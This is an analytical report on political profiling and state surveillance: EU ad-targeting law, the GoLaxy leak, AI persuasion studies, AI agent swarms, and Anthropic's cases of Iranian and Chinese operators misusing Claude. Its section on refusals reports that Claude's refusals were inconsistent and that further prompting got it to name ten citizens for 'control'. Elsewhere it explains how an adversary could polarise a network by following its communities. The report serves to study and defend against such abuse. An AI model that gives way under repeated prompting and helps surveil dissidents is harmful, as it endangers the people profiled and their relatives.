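The AI Act's ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data covers data such as faces and fingerprints, so it doesn't apply to a program that infers politics from Likes or follows. The Act also prohibits manipulation, but only if a system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Systems intended to influence how people vote can count as "high-risk", which doesn't ban them but imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight.

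The most specific rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. An advertiser may use personal data to target a political advertisement online only if the organisation responsible collected the data from the person concerned, that person gave explicit and separate consent for political advertising, and the targeting does not involve profiling with sensitive data. Cambridge Analytica's use of the friends' data would have met none of these conditions.

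According to the preamble, sorting people by presumed political belief counts as profiling with sensitive data, even if the sorting is wrong and whatever the advertiser calls the category. Advertisers need consent even if the person posted the data publicly. A preamble guides judges but doesn't bind them as the articles do, so courts will have to settle how far these protections extend.

Parties may still write to members and subscribers using details those people supplied, as long as they don't use personal data to select who gets which message. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting limits with their GDPR powers. People who see a targeted advertisement must also be able to learn which groups it was aimed at and why.

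### A reform still under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the AI Act to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR remains in force in early December.

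For network analysis, the definition of personal data matters most. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). A narrower definition could let a company that holds a graph with coded accounts argue that it has no personal data, although the pattern of ties may still identify people.

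Privacy groups object for other reasons. noyb's *KI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian campaign group on a leaked draft of the states' position, accuses the states of putting AI companies' profits before fundamental rights. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, makes a similar criticism of the agreed text, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, adds that the Commission proposed the changes without a full impact assessment. These objections are mainly about AI training, which is hard to separate from profiling because a model trained on personal data can end up inferring personal traits.

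### Google and Meta leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the new regulation took effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar announcement in July 2025 that also covered advertisements on social issues. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable.

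The regulation would have let them keep selling political advertisements without personal targeting, for instance next to articles on a given subject. Its wider duties probably weighed more heavily in their decision to leave than the limits on targeting. Sellers must identify political advertisements, label them and keep records. In the month before an election, larger firms must also answer official requests within 48 hours. Fines for breaking these duties can reach 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover. The definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation, so a company would have to judge many borderline cases.

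Civil society groups had wanted limits on profiling, and many were dismayed to lose the advertising as well. A charity campaigning on housing or climate can no longer pay to reach people on Facebook, and neither can a new party, while a well-known politician with a million followers hardly needs to. Some critics saw the platforms' withdrawal as a way to pressure lawmakers, which is possible but hard to prove. The withdrawal ended the official sale of finely targeted political advertisements on some of the largest platforms, which achieved part of the law's purpose more crudely than the law required.

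### A party targets "Community 14"

Suppose a political party downloads the public follows of 50,000 accounts in one city and runs the Louvain algorithm on them. Community 14 has 4,000 members who mostly follow cycling clubs, bakeries and a local theatre. Nobody has labelled it political. The party notices that its posts do well there and wants to show these 4,000 people an advertisement about bus lanes.

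Under the GDPR, the account names and follows are personal data, so the party needs a legal basis even to run the analysis. Article 9 also applies if community membership reveals political opinions. If the party chose the community because it expected support there, it has sorted people by presumed politics, even if it calls them cyclists or Community 14.

The case is quicker to decide under the political advertising regulation, which requires that the data come from the people targeted and that they agree to its use for political targeting. The party took the data from a public feed, not from the members, and none of them agreed to political targeting. The advertisement is therefore unlawful whether or not the community is political, so nobody has to prove what an unnamed cluster means.

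The case is harder if the platform sells the advertisement and finds the community among its own users, all of whom have consented. How both the regulation and the Digital Services Act apply then depends on whether membership in the community reveals a user's political views. If 80 percent of Community 14 supports the party, compared with 30 percent of the city, it surely does. At 35 percent the answer is unclear, and a platform that never measures the figure can say that it doesn't know.

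Users also consent individually, but Ana's place in a community depends on her friends' ties as well as her own. If half the users consent, independently of one another, only a quarter of friendships join two people who have both agreed. The platform must either find communities using only those friendships or include the ties of people who refused. The regulation doesn't specify whether a person's refusal also protects their tie to a friend who consented.

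Some uses fall outside the advertising rules. The party could lawfully reach many of the same people without personal data by buying space beside articles about cycling. It could also use the map of communities to decide where to hold meetings or what its candidates should talk about. Only the GDPR would restrict that analysis, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice it. The platform's ordinary feed might also show the party's unpaid posts mainly to Community 14, because that community's members tend to click on them. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes a party's in-house messages, but its definition of a political advertising service excludes platforms that carry a message for free. It is unclear how far the targeting limits apply to such a feed, and the withdrawal of Google and Meta has made unpaid posts more important to parties.

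## GoLaxy and the evidence on tailored political persuasion

The European advertising rules do little against people who open fake accounts and pose as ordinary users. GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing, offered the Chinese government a system for doing this on a large scale. In April 2025 a security researcher sent 399 pages of the company's internal files to Brett Goldstein, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University. Goldstein read them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who knows Mandarin, and the two published them that September in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

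A disgruntled employee apparently leaked the GoLaxy documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Some are presentations meant to impress clients or superiors. Most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and much of the technology they describe is therefore older than today's language models.

### Politicians, parties and a disputed number

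The material on Taiwan is the most detailed. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed it, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the findings. GoLaxy had files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant. It had also built a "Taiwan knowledge graph", a network whose nodes can be people, organisations or places and whose edges have labels such as "founded" or "leads". The graph linked parties to their leaders and recorded each party's attitude toward China. An analyst could use it to find which politicians in the camp most critical of Beijing led campaigns in a particular town.

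GoLaxy started with Taiwan's well-known parties and camps, so this isn't community detection. Those known groups are enough for profiling politicians, whose allegiances are public.

Another project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" or "objective", with at least 1,000 key people in each category. These targets don't show that the work was completed. Quotas are also a questionable way to classify people, since they require staff to find 1,000 hardliners even if fewer exist.

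The best-known figure from the leak, 117 members of the US Congress, is uncertain because reports of it conflict. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members, and that all the members listed in the documents were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*, based on a briefing by the Vanderbilt researchers, gives the figure as at least 117 sitting lawmakers. But The Online Citizen describes a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting members. The accounts may refer to different pages, or somebody may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a headcount.

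Reports also give different counts of the other Americans. The New York Times counted more than 2,000 political and public figures and, separately, some 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen reported more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein said the American pages contain many headshots but leave it unclear what data the company had collected. An embassy might well keep a similar list of politicians with photographs. Former US officials told The New York Times they had seen no GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

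### Claims about GoPro and evidence of its use

GoLaxy called its main product the Smart (or Intelligent) Propaganda System, "GoPro" for short. It had four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Part | GoLaxy's claim | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The system follows political events and opinion across many platforms | The leak includes a report on 634,448 items from one week before Taiwan's 2024 election |
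| Finding targets | It narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors and over 100 opinion leaders | Only the company's own account |
| Writing | It produces text tailored to particular audiences | In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwan; whether GoPro wrote or sent any is unclear |
| Distribution | A central dashboard runs hundreds of fake accounts | Doublethink Lab confidently identified four accounts |

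Goldstein and Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational". The last row of the table only weakly supports that claim. Two of the four accounts had GoLaxy engineers among their followers or friends, a mistake a more careful operator would avoid, so there may be other undiscovered accounts. But Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, notes that the known accounts were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. The documents also record trouble creating fake people on Facebook and a shortage of money.

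In the documents, the company claimed to have identified the 180,000 Hong Kong accounts and then spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 National Security Law. It also claimed to have used fake Facebook accounts during the pandemic to amplify Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policies. This apparently had little effect, since public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policies. In Taiwan, the party that Beijing opposed won the presidency in 2024. Benson pointed out that this doesn't prove the propaganda failed, because nobody knows how the party would have done without it.

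Renée DiResta, who has studied such operations for years, said in the same discussion that contractors tend to brag in their internal documents. Reports from Chinese networks typically give the number of messages sent. When DiResta's team at Stanford examined such networks, most of the accounts had never received a reply.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiles, and denied doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it is an independent business with no ties to any government agency. That last claim is hard to believe, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded the company. GoLaxy's internal client list includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. After The New York Times asked for comment, GoLaxy removed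 references to its government work from its website. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein describes watching the pages disappear.

GoLaxy is one of many such companies and was already selling a system for monitoring public opinion in 2009. Ohlberg traces the industry to the Communist Party's long-standing view of public opinion as a threat. Demand for monitoring grew after a 2016 directive made Chinese government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to public anger online. Courts, hospitals and tax offices came to buy it routinely, and some suppliers have expanded abroad. In China, censorship removes rival voices for them, but on foreign platforms they have to compete for attention and avoid detection.

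### An Iranian opposition network

Organisations other than governments do this too. In a 2026 report, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described an influence operation aimed at Iranians. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media. Anthropic thought the operation was probably directed centrally but couldn't verify to what extent.

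The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to build profiles of people inside Iran. They then grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group. They also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The network also used some 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people.

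This evidence is stronger than the GoLaxy files in one respect, because Anthropic could see what the operators asked its model to do, while many of the GoLaxy pages are a company's description of itself. But a model's developer sees little of the audience, and Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the operation's accounts attracted. It placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations on six levels by how far they spread.

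The people profiled could come to harm even if they ignored every message. A file that records an Iranian's politics and past arrests would be useful to the Iranian security services if they stole it or the operators carelessly exposed it. Anthropic banned the accounts, which stopped the use of Claude, but the operators presumably still have the files.

### Why a map of communities could help a manipulator

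The MEK-linked operators grouped people by their traits, much as Cambridge Analytica had. A map of who knows whom adds useful information, because people influence their friends. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) studies an adversary who has no preferred opinion and only wants people to disagree.

They used a standard model in which everyone has a fixed private opinion and an expressed opinion that can change. In each round, a person's expressed opinion becomes the average of their private opinion and what their friends currently express. If all the weights are equal, the rounds settle at

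z = (I + L)⁻¹ s

Here s lists the private opinions, z lists the final expressed opinions, and I is the identity matrix. L is the graph's Laplacian, which has each person's number of friends on its diagonal and −1 in the entries for each pair of friends.

Take the choir (Ana, Ben and Chloe) and the football team (Dan, Eva and Finn), whose only link is the friendship between Chloe and Dan. Suppose all six start at 0 on some question and an outsider can push each private opinion up or down by 1. The outsider either pushes the choir up and the team down, or mixes the pushes by moving Ana, Chloe and Eva up and the others down. Disagreement is the sum of the squared differences between friends, and polarisation is the sum of everyone's squared distances from the average:

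| Pushes | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Eva | Finn | Disagreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.38 | 1.06 | 0.44 |

The outsider makes the same effort in both cases, but following the groups produces more than six times as much polarisation. Ana and Ben reinforce each other when the outsider pushes them in the same direction, and largely cancel each other out when it pushes them in opposite directions.

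Gaitonde and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the adversary wants to maximise disagreement plus polarisation, the best plan always follows the eigenvector for λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. This eigenvector roughly splits the network where the fewest ties cross, often between two communities. Disagreement plus polarisation can't exceed R²/(1 + λ₂), where R² is the adversary's budget, the sum of the squared pushes. More ties between communities generally raise λ₂, so a well-connected network is harder to divide.

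The result depends on how much people listen to their friends. If the six ignored one another, their expressed opinions would stay at 1 or −1. The mixed pushes would then leave five pairs of friends in disagreement, while the group pushes would leave only one. An adversary interested only in disagreement would therefore do better without using the communities.

The model also assumes that the adversary can change private opinions directly and only has to choose whose, which leaves out the hardest part of propaganda. Everyone starts in agreement, and friendships never change. People always move towards their friends' views, and an argument never pushes them the other way. The adversary also needs the whole friendship graph, which a platform has but an outsider usually has to piece together.

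In *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, DeBuse and Warnick (2024) relaxed one of these assumptions by letting ties form and dissolve as opinions changed. They then added artificial influencers that tried to steer the network. Their network consisted of 50 simulated users who followed a rule for averaging opinions, so the study shows what would happen if people behaved that way, but not whether they do.

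The same map can also help a defender. Gaitonde and colleagues consider one who makes chosen individuals harder to influence, for instance through media education, before the adversary acts. They showed that a computer can efficiently work out the best way to distribute this protection. A public body using this method would need the same detailed record of who knows whom that makes manipulation easier.

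### Swarms of AI agents

Gaitonde and colleagues left open how an adversary would deliver the pushes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) propose one answer in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. The agents can also work across several platforms. Such a swarm could map a network, find its communities and address each using its own slang and cultural references.

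The main danger they see is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable if those others formed their views independently. Fifty neighbours who separately complain about a polling station are good evidence of a problem, but fifty complaints from accounts run by one operator are no better evidence than a single complaint. A swarm spread over several communities could make an opinion look popular everywhere, even among people who usually disagree.

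Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are conditional and that platform design could reduce them. Known operations have some features of a swarm. The MEK-linked network used a shared agent platform with long-term memory files, so Claude could keep producing content without a person directing every session. A committee still approved the work. GoLaxy's plans also relied on staff to create and maintain the accounts.

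Automation doesn't guarantee an audience either. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on several covert operations that had used its models. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told NPR that AI had not generally brought them more engagement (*OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, 2025). However, OpenAI had disrupted most of the operations early, so they had little time to find an audience.

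### How much tailoring adds

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether political messages persuade better when they are tailored to the reader. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, they first tested advertisements about US policy issues on survey participants. They then trained a program to choose the most promising advertisement for each kind of person and tried its choices on new participants. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an average of 70 percent or more.

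The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, though, and matching advertisements to more than one trait brought no detectable gain over matching them to a single well-chosen trait.

Language models can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from prewritten ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a survey experiment with 8,587 people in which GPT-4 wrote messages using personal details participants had given. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points on average, and the untailored ones by 6.20. This gap could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Using more details, or different ones, made no difference.

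*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to conversations. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. On this evidence, a propagandist would gain more from improving the model than from collecting more data about the audience.

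A smaller experiment suggests, by contrast, that personal data helped GPT-4 persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts such as the participant's age and politics. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 percent higher odds of increasing agreement than a human without them, with a plausible range of 26 to 161 percent. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably better than a human. But each version of the debate had few participants, so the much larger British study should probably count for more.

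Goldstein said in the podcast that the researchers fed people's LinkedIn profiles to a language model, which wrote each of them an invitation to present a paper at a distant location. An AI-generated phone call followed, and he said 70 to 80 percent clicked through. He gave no figure for untailored invitations, so the effect of tailoring is unknown. Clicking on a flattering invitation is also much easier than changing one's politics, though a click may be all an operator needs to start a conversation or recruit someone.

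### Repeated contact in a real community

Participants in these experiments know they are in a study, typically read one message or have one conversation, and answer questions about it soon afterwards. A patient influence operation like the MEK-linked one can instead reach its targets repeatedly over weeks, through an account they already know. No survey of this kind measures the effect on a cycling forum member of hearing the same rumour from six people who have chatted with them about gears for a year.

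The studies also tailored messages mostly to individual traits. A swarm of fake accounts would try to adopt a community's manners and make it look as if its members agreed. People might then pass the message on to friends who had never encountered a fake account. A survey that treats each participant separately can't detect this spread.

Surveys can also overstate the danger, because participants agree to read a message that most people on a real platform would scroll past or never see. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the operation's content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that operation, so the findings may not apply to persistent AI agents.

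A direct test would have to compare communities that fake accounts had entered with similar ones they had not. Researchers could hardly justify deceiving whole communities for months about real politics, so they mostly have to study operations that others run. Benson said researchers must first learn to detect the fake accounts, because they can't measure whom the accounts reached without knowing how many there are. Governments also face a legal obstacle. According to Defense One, US intelligence officials said they never assessed how well foreign campaigns worked in 2024 because analysts would have had to comb through Americans' posts.

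Some uses of these files don't depend on persuasion, because the operator only needs to know whom to target. A government could give the list of 3,000 key actors in Hong Kong to the police, who can enforce the National Security Law against the people on it. The "hardliner" category in Taiwan could serve as a list of people to harass, and a swarm would make harassment easier.

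## An Iranian surveillance unit's network analysis and other state uses of AI

Iranian security agencies were using Claude to help draw up lists of people in 2026. One organisation analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and the diaspora. Anthropic calls this case GTG-34007 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). It describes the case in its September 2026 report, which also covers the MEK-linked influence operation.

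The term "Iranian surveillance unit" covers two units, which had 16 Claude accounts between them. Anthropic is highly confident that both were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit, which has seven departments and offices across the provinces, used Claude largely for analysis. The other, a provincial unit in Qom, used it to write software, including a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social network users. The units did not share code or staff, but both fed data into the same central case system, called Arman.

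### From tweets to files on people

The organisation asked Claude to assess the text of a large volume of posts for what the organisation regarded as opposition sentiment. It also ran a social-network analysis, which can identify accounts with an unusual position in the graph.

Anthropic does not say which ties the organisation used, whether it looked for communities or how it arrived at 39 names. One textbook measure of a person's position in a graph counts how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. In the graph of six friends, Chloe lies on that path for six of the ten pairs of other people, and Ana for none. Chloe ranks far above Ana only because Chloe and Dan share an office. On Twitter, a reporter reposted by two rival opposition camps could likewise rank high without belonging to either.

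A short list makes surveillance practical, because one officer can follow 39 accounts but can't closely read 155,216 tweets. In its overview of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says the unit "selected" these accounts to monitor, so the analysis apparently ended in a decision about whom to watch. Someone could also check a list this short by hand and remove the reporter. But an officer looking for opponents has little reason to clear anyone, and the people listed can't object to a list they don't know about.

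Arman held files on people, each containing the person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action". One of the units built tools to identify the people behind accounts under false names, for instance by linking phone numbers to identities. Both units entered what they collected into Arman. Anthropic doesn't report what officers entered under "action", or whether all 39 accounts led to a file.

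The organisation also claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, or about 17 a day. This figure is separate from the 39 accounts and is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because an organisation with offices across the country could profile that many people without a language model. The figure may also be inflated, since a security body has as much reason as a contractor like GoLaxy to impress its superiors.

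Even if the figure is accurate, it is a tiny share of a population of roughly 90 million. That fits the British government's *Country policy and information note* (2025) on Iran, updated in January 2026, which found no evidence that Iran monitors the online activity of all its citizens. But the note says that the authorities heavily monitor the internet and that Iranian intelligence officers target prominent dissidents abroad. Choosing whom to watch is therefore an important step, and network analysis is one way to do it.

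### A private group, a commercial platform and Uyghurs in Syria

Another Iranian operator built tools to analyse a private Telegram group with 244 members, including the network among them. The data came from an export made the same day, so the operator presumably had help from a member or access to a member's phone or account. The operator already had the group, so it did not need to find one. A complete membership list also avoids the problem of missing members that Kim, Jin and colleagues pointed out in SubGNN.

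A membership list does not show a group's internal structure. If sharing the group counts as a tie, all 244 people are tied to one another by 29,646 identical edges, and nobody stands out. An analyst needs ties that differ from pair to pair, such as replies, to tell an organiser from someone who joined and never spoke, but both are on the list. Anthropic does not say which kind of tie the operator used, who the members were or what came of the analysis.

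In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform for users in the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform also sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

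This was text classification. The operator chose the six groups in advance, and a program can assign people to them by reading their posts, without knowing who follows whom. The scheme is also crude because the groups overlap. A young conscript from a village could count as youth, military or rural, and a confidence rating doesn't help to choose one when all three are true. Sarcasm and very short posts, which misled the model in Salloum and colleagues' Bluesky study, could also cause the program to label an S2T customer's critics as supporters, or the reverse. The finished briefings were in formal Arabic and looked like government reports, which would make such errors hard for a reader to notice.

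In the Syria operation, an operator aligned with the Chinese government extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to match identities across platforms, map networks and profile individuals. The operator aimed to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian Army. China designates these units as terrorist, and most governments would regard gathering intelligence on armed groups as legitimate. But the operator also monitored Uyghur journalists abroad and planned to get their accounts suspended through mass reporting. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself.

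The profiles recorded money troubles, disillusionment and separation from family. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Most of the studies described so far treat a tie as evidence of what a person is like, but here the tie is useful in itself because the Chinese authorities can put pressure on the relative. In *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026) describe threats against family members in China as a specific feature of the government's monitoring of people overseas. They work at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital threats to civil society.

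Most of the remaining Chinese cases involved reading and writing text. A municipal cyber police unit automated daily reports on sensitive incidents. A state security bureau had Claude write briefings on dissidents abroad, with details such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student obtained a list of ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

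| Case | Material | Network analysis | Work with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian organisation | 155,216 tweets | Documented; produced 39 names | Judging opposition sentiment |
| Private Telegram group | Export covering 244 members | Documented; result unknown | None described |
| S2T platform | Batches of about 25 posts | None described | Inferring location, group and politics |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Over 100 WhatsApp groups, dozens of Telegram channels | Documented; method unknown | Profiles, translation, recruitment messages |
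| Chinese police and state security offices | Posts, articles, a government database | None described | Daily reports, names for "control" |

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. That is true of the communities involved, which these governments have watched for decades, but it may be less true of individuals, because an office that needs a trained analyst for every dossier has to limit itself to more prominent people. One Chinese operator had Claude compile dossiers on religious figures across Asia, ranging from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

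### Refusals, detection and bans

All these operators broke Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, including dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. The policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but it won't deter a security agency that expects to break it, so protection depends on what the model refuses and what the company detects.

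Claude's refusals were inconsistent. In the GTG-34007 case it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software. It refused to help the operator in Syria with covert interrogation and the large-scale creation of fake people, yet it drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. It refused to write a weekly report for the Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced the guidance that named ten citizens. In a linked case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledges these failures and says it is using them to develop new safeguards and train its models.

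The Iranian pattern makes sense because a request to profile a named dissident is plainly harmful, while a request to build a web page for case files looks like ordinary office software. Network analysis is especially difficult because a sociologist and a security service would use the same code. A model that refused all such work would turn away most researchers in this field, but if it accepts, it has to judge the purpose from what the user chooses to reveal.

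Investigators have an advantage over a model that judges one request at a time because they can review many sessions together, but they have to do so early enough to prevent harm. Anthropic caught the S2T platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that its operators had used the later stages against real people. Anthropic was too late to stop the Qom unit from releasing its Firefox extension, and conversations with targets in Syria were already under way.

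Banning a user from Claude doesn't delete what Claude has already helped them make, and Mali is the clearest example. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to design Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number without asking the user for a court order. The service could use the platform's call records to repeat, on a much larger scale, the community detection that Blondel and colleagues did on Belgian phone calls. Anthropic lists inferring secret meetings among the platform's features but doesn't mention community detection.

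Lakana 360 runs on the service's own computers with local AI models, so the platform kept working after the consultant was banned and lost access to a programming assistant. Klein told Axios that other banned or frustrated users have moved to open-source models. They may not lose much, since all the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

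Sharing what investigators learn can have a wider effect than a ban. Anthropic says it passed identifying details to other companies and to authorities where an operation had effects beyond its own platform, and in the S2T case to partners who track surveillance vendors. Unlike an AI company, a social network can remove fake accounts and a browser's maker can block a malicious extension. Anthropic also receives tips, and one from OpenAI led it to an influence operation in Kenya. None of this helps against a platform like Mali's, which the government owns.

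### What is known about the people targeted

Almost everything known about these operations comes from Anthropic, whose model the operators used. As in the MEK-linked case, Anthropic could see the operators' requests. It has an interest in showing that it catches abuse, although it also published several failures it could have left out. It chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse, so they can't show how common such surveillance is. An AI company also can't see work that an agency does with another model.

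Outside evidence supports parts of this account. The S2T platform closely resembles a product in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Forbidden Stories reporters Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) also obtained contracts showing that Iranian authorities secretly bought the Russian facial recognition program FindFace in 2019, and they name the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry among the agencies involved. But FindFace is a different tool, and the purchase doesn't confirm the 39 accounts or the 6,388 profiles. Anthropic's own figures aren't entirely consistent, since it reports "hundreds of thousands" of posts in its overview but 155,216 in the case study.

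The evidence is weakest on what these operations led to. Anthropic reports no arrest, threat or attack that followed from the Iranian list, but it couldn't easily have seen one. OpenAI had more evidence of real-world effects in a case from February 2026. A Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad, and OpenAI's investigators matched entries to real events, including a fabricated obituary, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026). They could do this because the official recorded completed actions as well as plans.

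Such targeting can lead to criminal penalties and pressure on relatives. According to the British note, penalties under Iran's computer crimes law range from fines to prison and, for offences against "public morality and chastity", death. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries who had been targets of repression, according to CIVICUS Lens. Half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad. The proportion among all exiles is surely lower, since the interviewees were already known to be targets. The speed suggests that somebody was quickly identifying protesters and looking up their families, work that the operators in Anthropic's cases were giving to Claude, but it doesn't show that AI was involved.

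In Anthropic's cases, agencies that already had targets, files and informants used AI to replace some of their translators, analysts and programmers. This supports a narrower claim than Tech Policy Press's description of AI as "a core engine" of digital repression across borders. Even this limited use may be bad enough for the people on the lists, and some of the harm occurs even if no one opens the "action" tab. In earlier interviews by Citizen Lab researchers, people facing such threats described fear and isolation, and some censored themselves or gave up activism.

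### The Citizen Lab proposals

In their Citizen Lab analysis of Anthropic's report, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) recommend how AI companies should respond to transnational repression, which is a government's efforts to intimidate or silence people beyond its borders. The anoni.net community's article *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) sets out their recommendations, which are based on the UN's principles for business and human rights. Under these recommendations, companies would treat this repression as a separate category from domestic surveillance and influence operations, and report on it in a standard form. At present nobody can tell whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI see more or less of it than Anthropic.

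They also want companies to notify those affected. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but the people in an Iranian file may never have used Claude, and Anthropic may know only a Twitter name. Pundyk and colleagues therefore propose warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can use. Such a warning could at least prompt members of a private group to ask who can export its contents. It would be less useful to someone whose name is already in Arman, and a vague warning could spread the fear that surveillance causes. Where a company has account names, as Anthropic did with the 39, a direct message would probably be more helpful, though it might alert the operators during an investigation.

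The researchers credit Anthropic with stopping several operations before large-scale use, but note that further prompting sometimes overcame a refusal. They recommend that companies look for social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of vulnerabilities and inference of political leanings in combination, instead of relying on words that sound repressive. This would suit the cases above much better, because the operators often wrote in bland administrative language.

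It would also flag some legitimate work. Research like the Bluesky study by Nogara and colleagues combines two of these activities, and a human rights group investigating attacks on activists might well add locations. Such users probably far outnumber security agencies, so most flags could be wrong, as with the Reddit forecasts. Human review could correct many of these errors, but detecting a combination of activities requires monitoring a customer's conversations over time.

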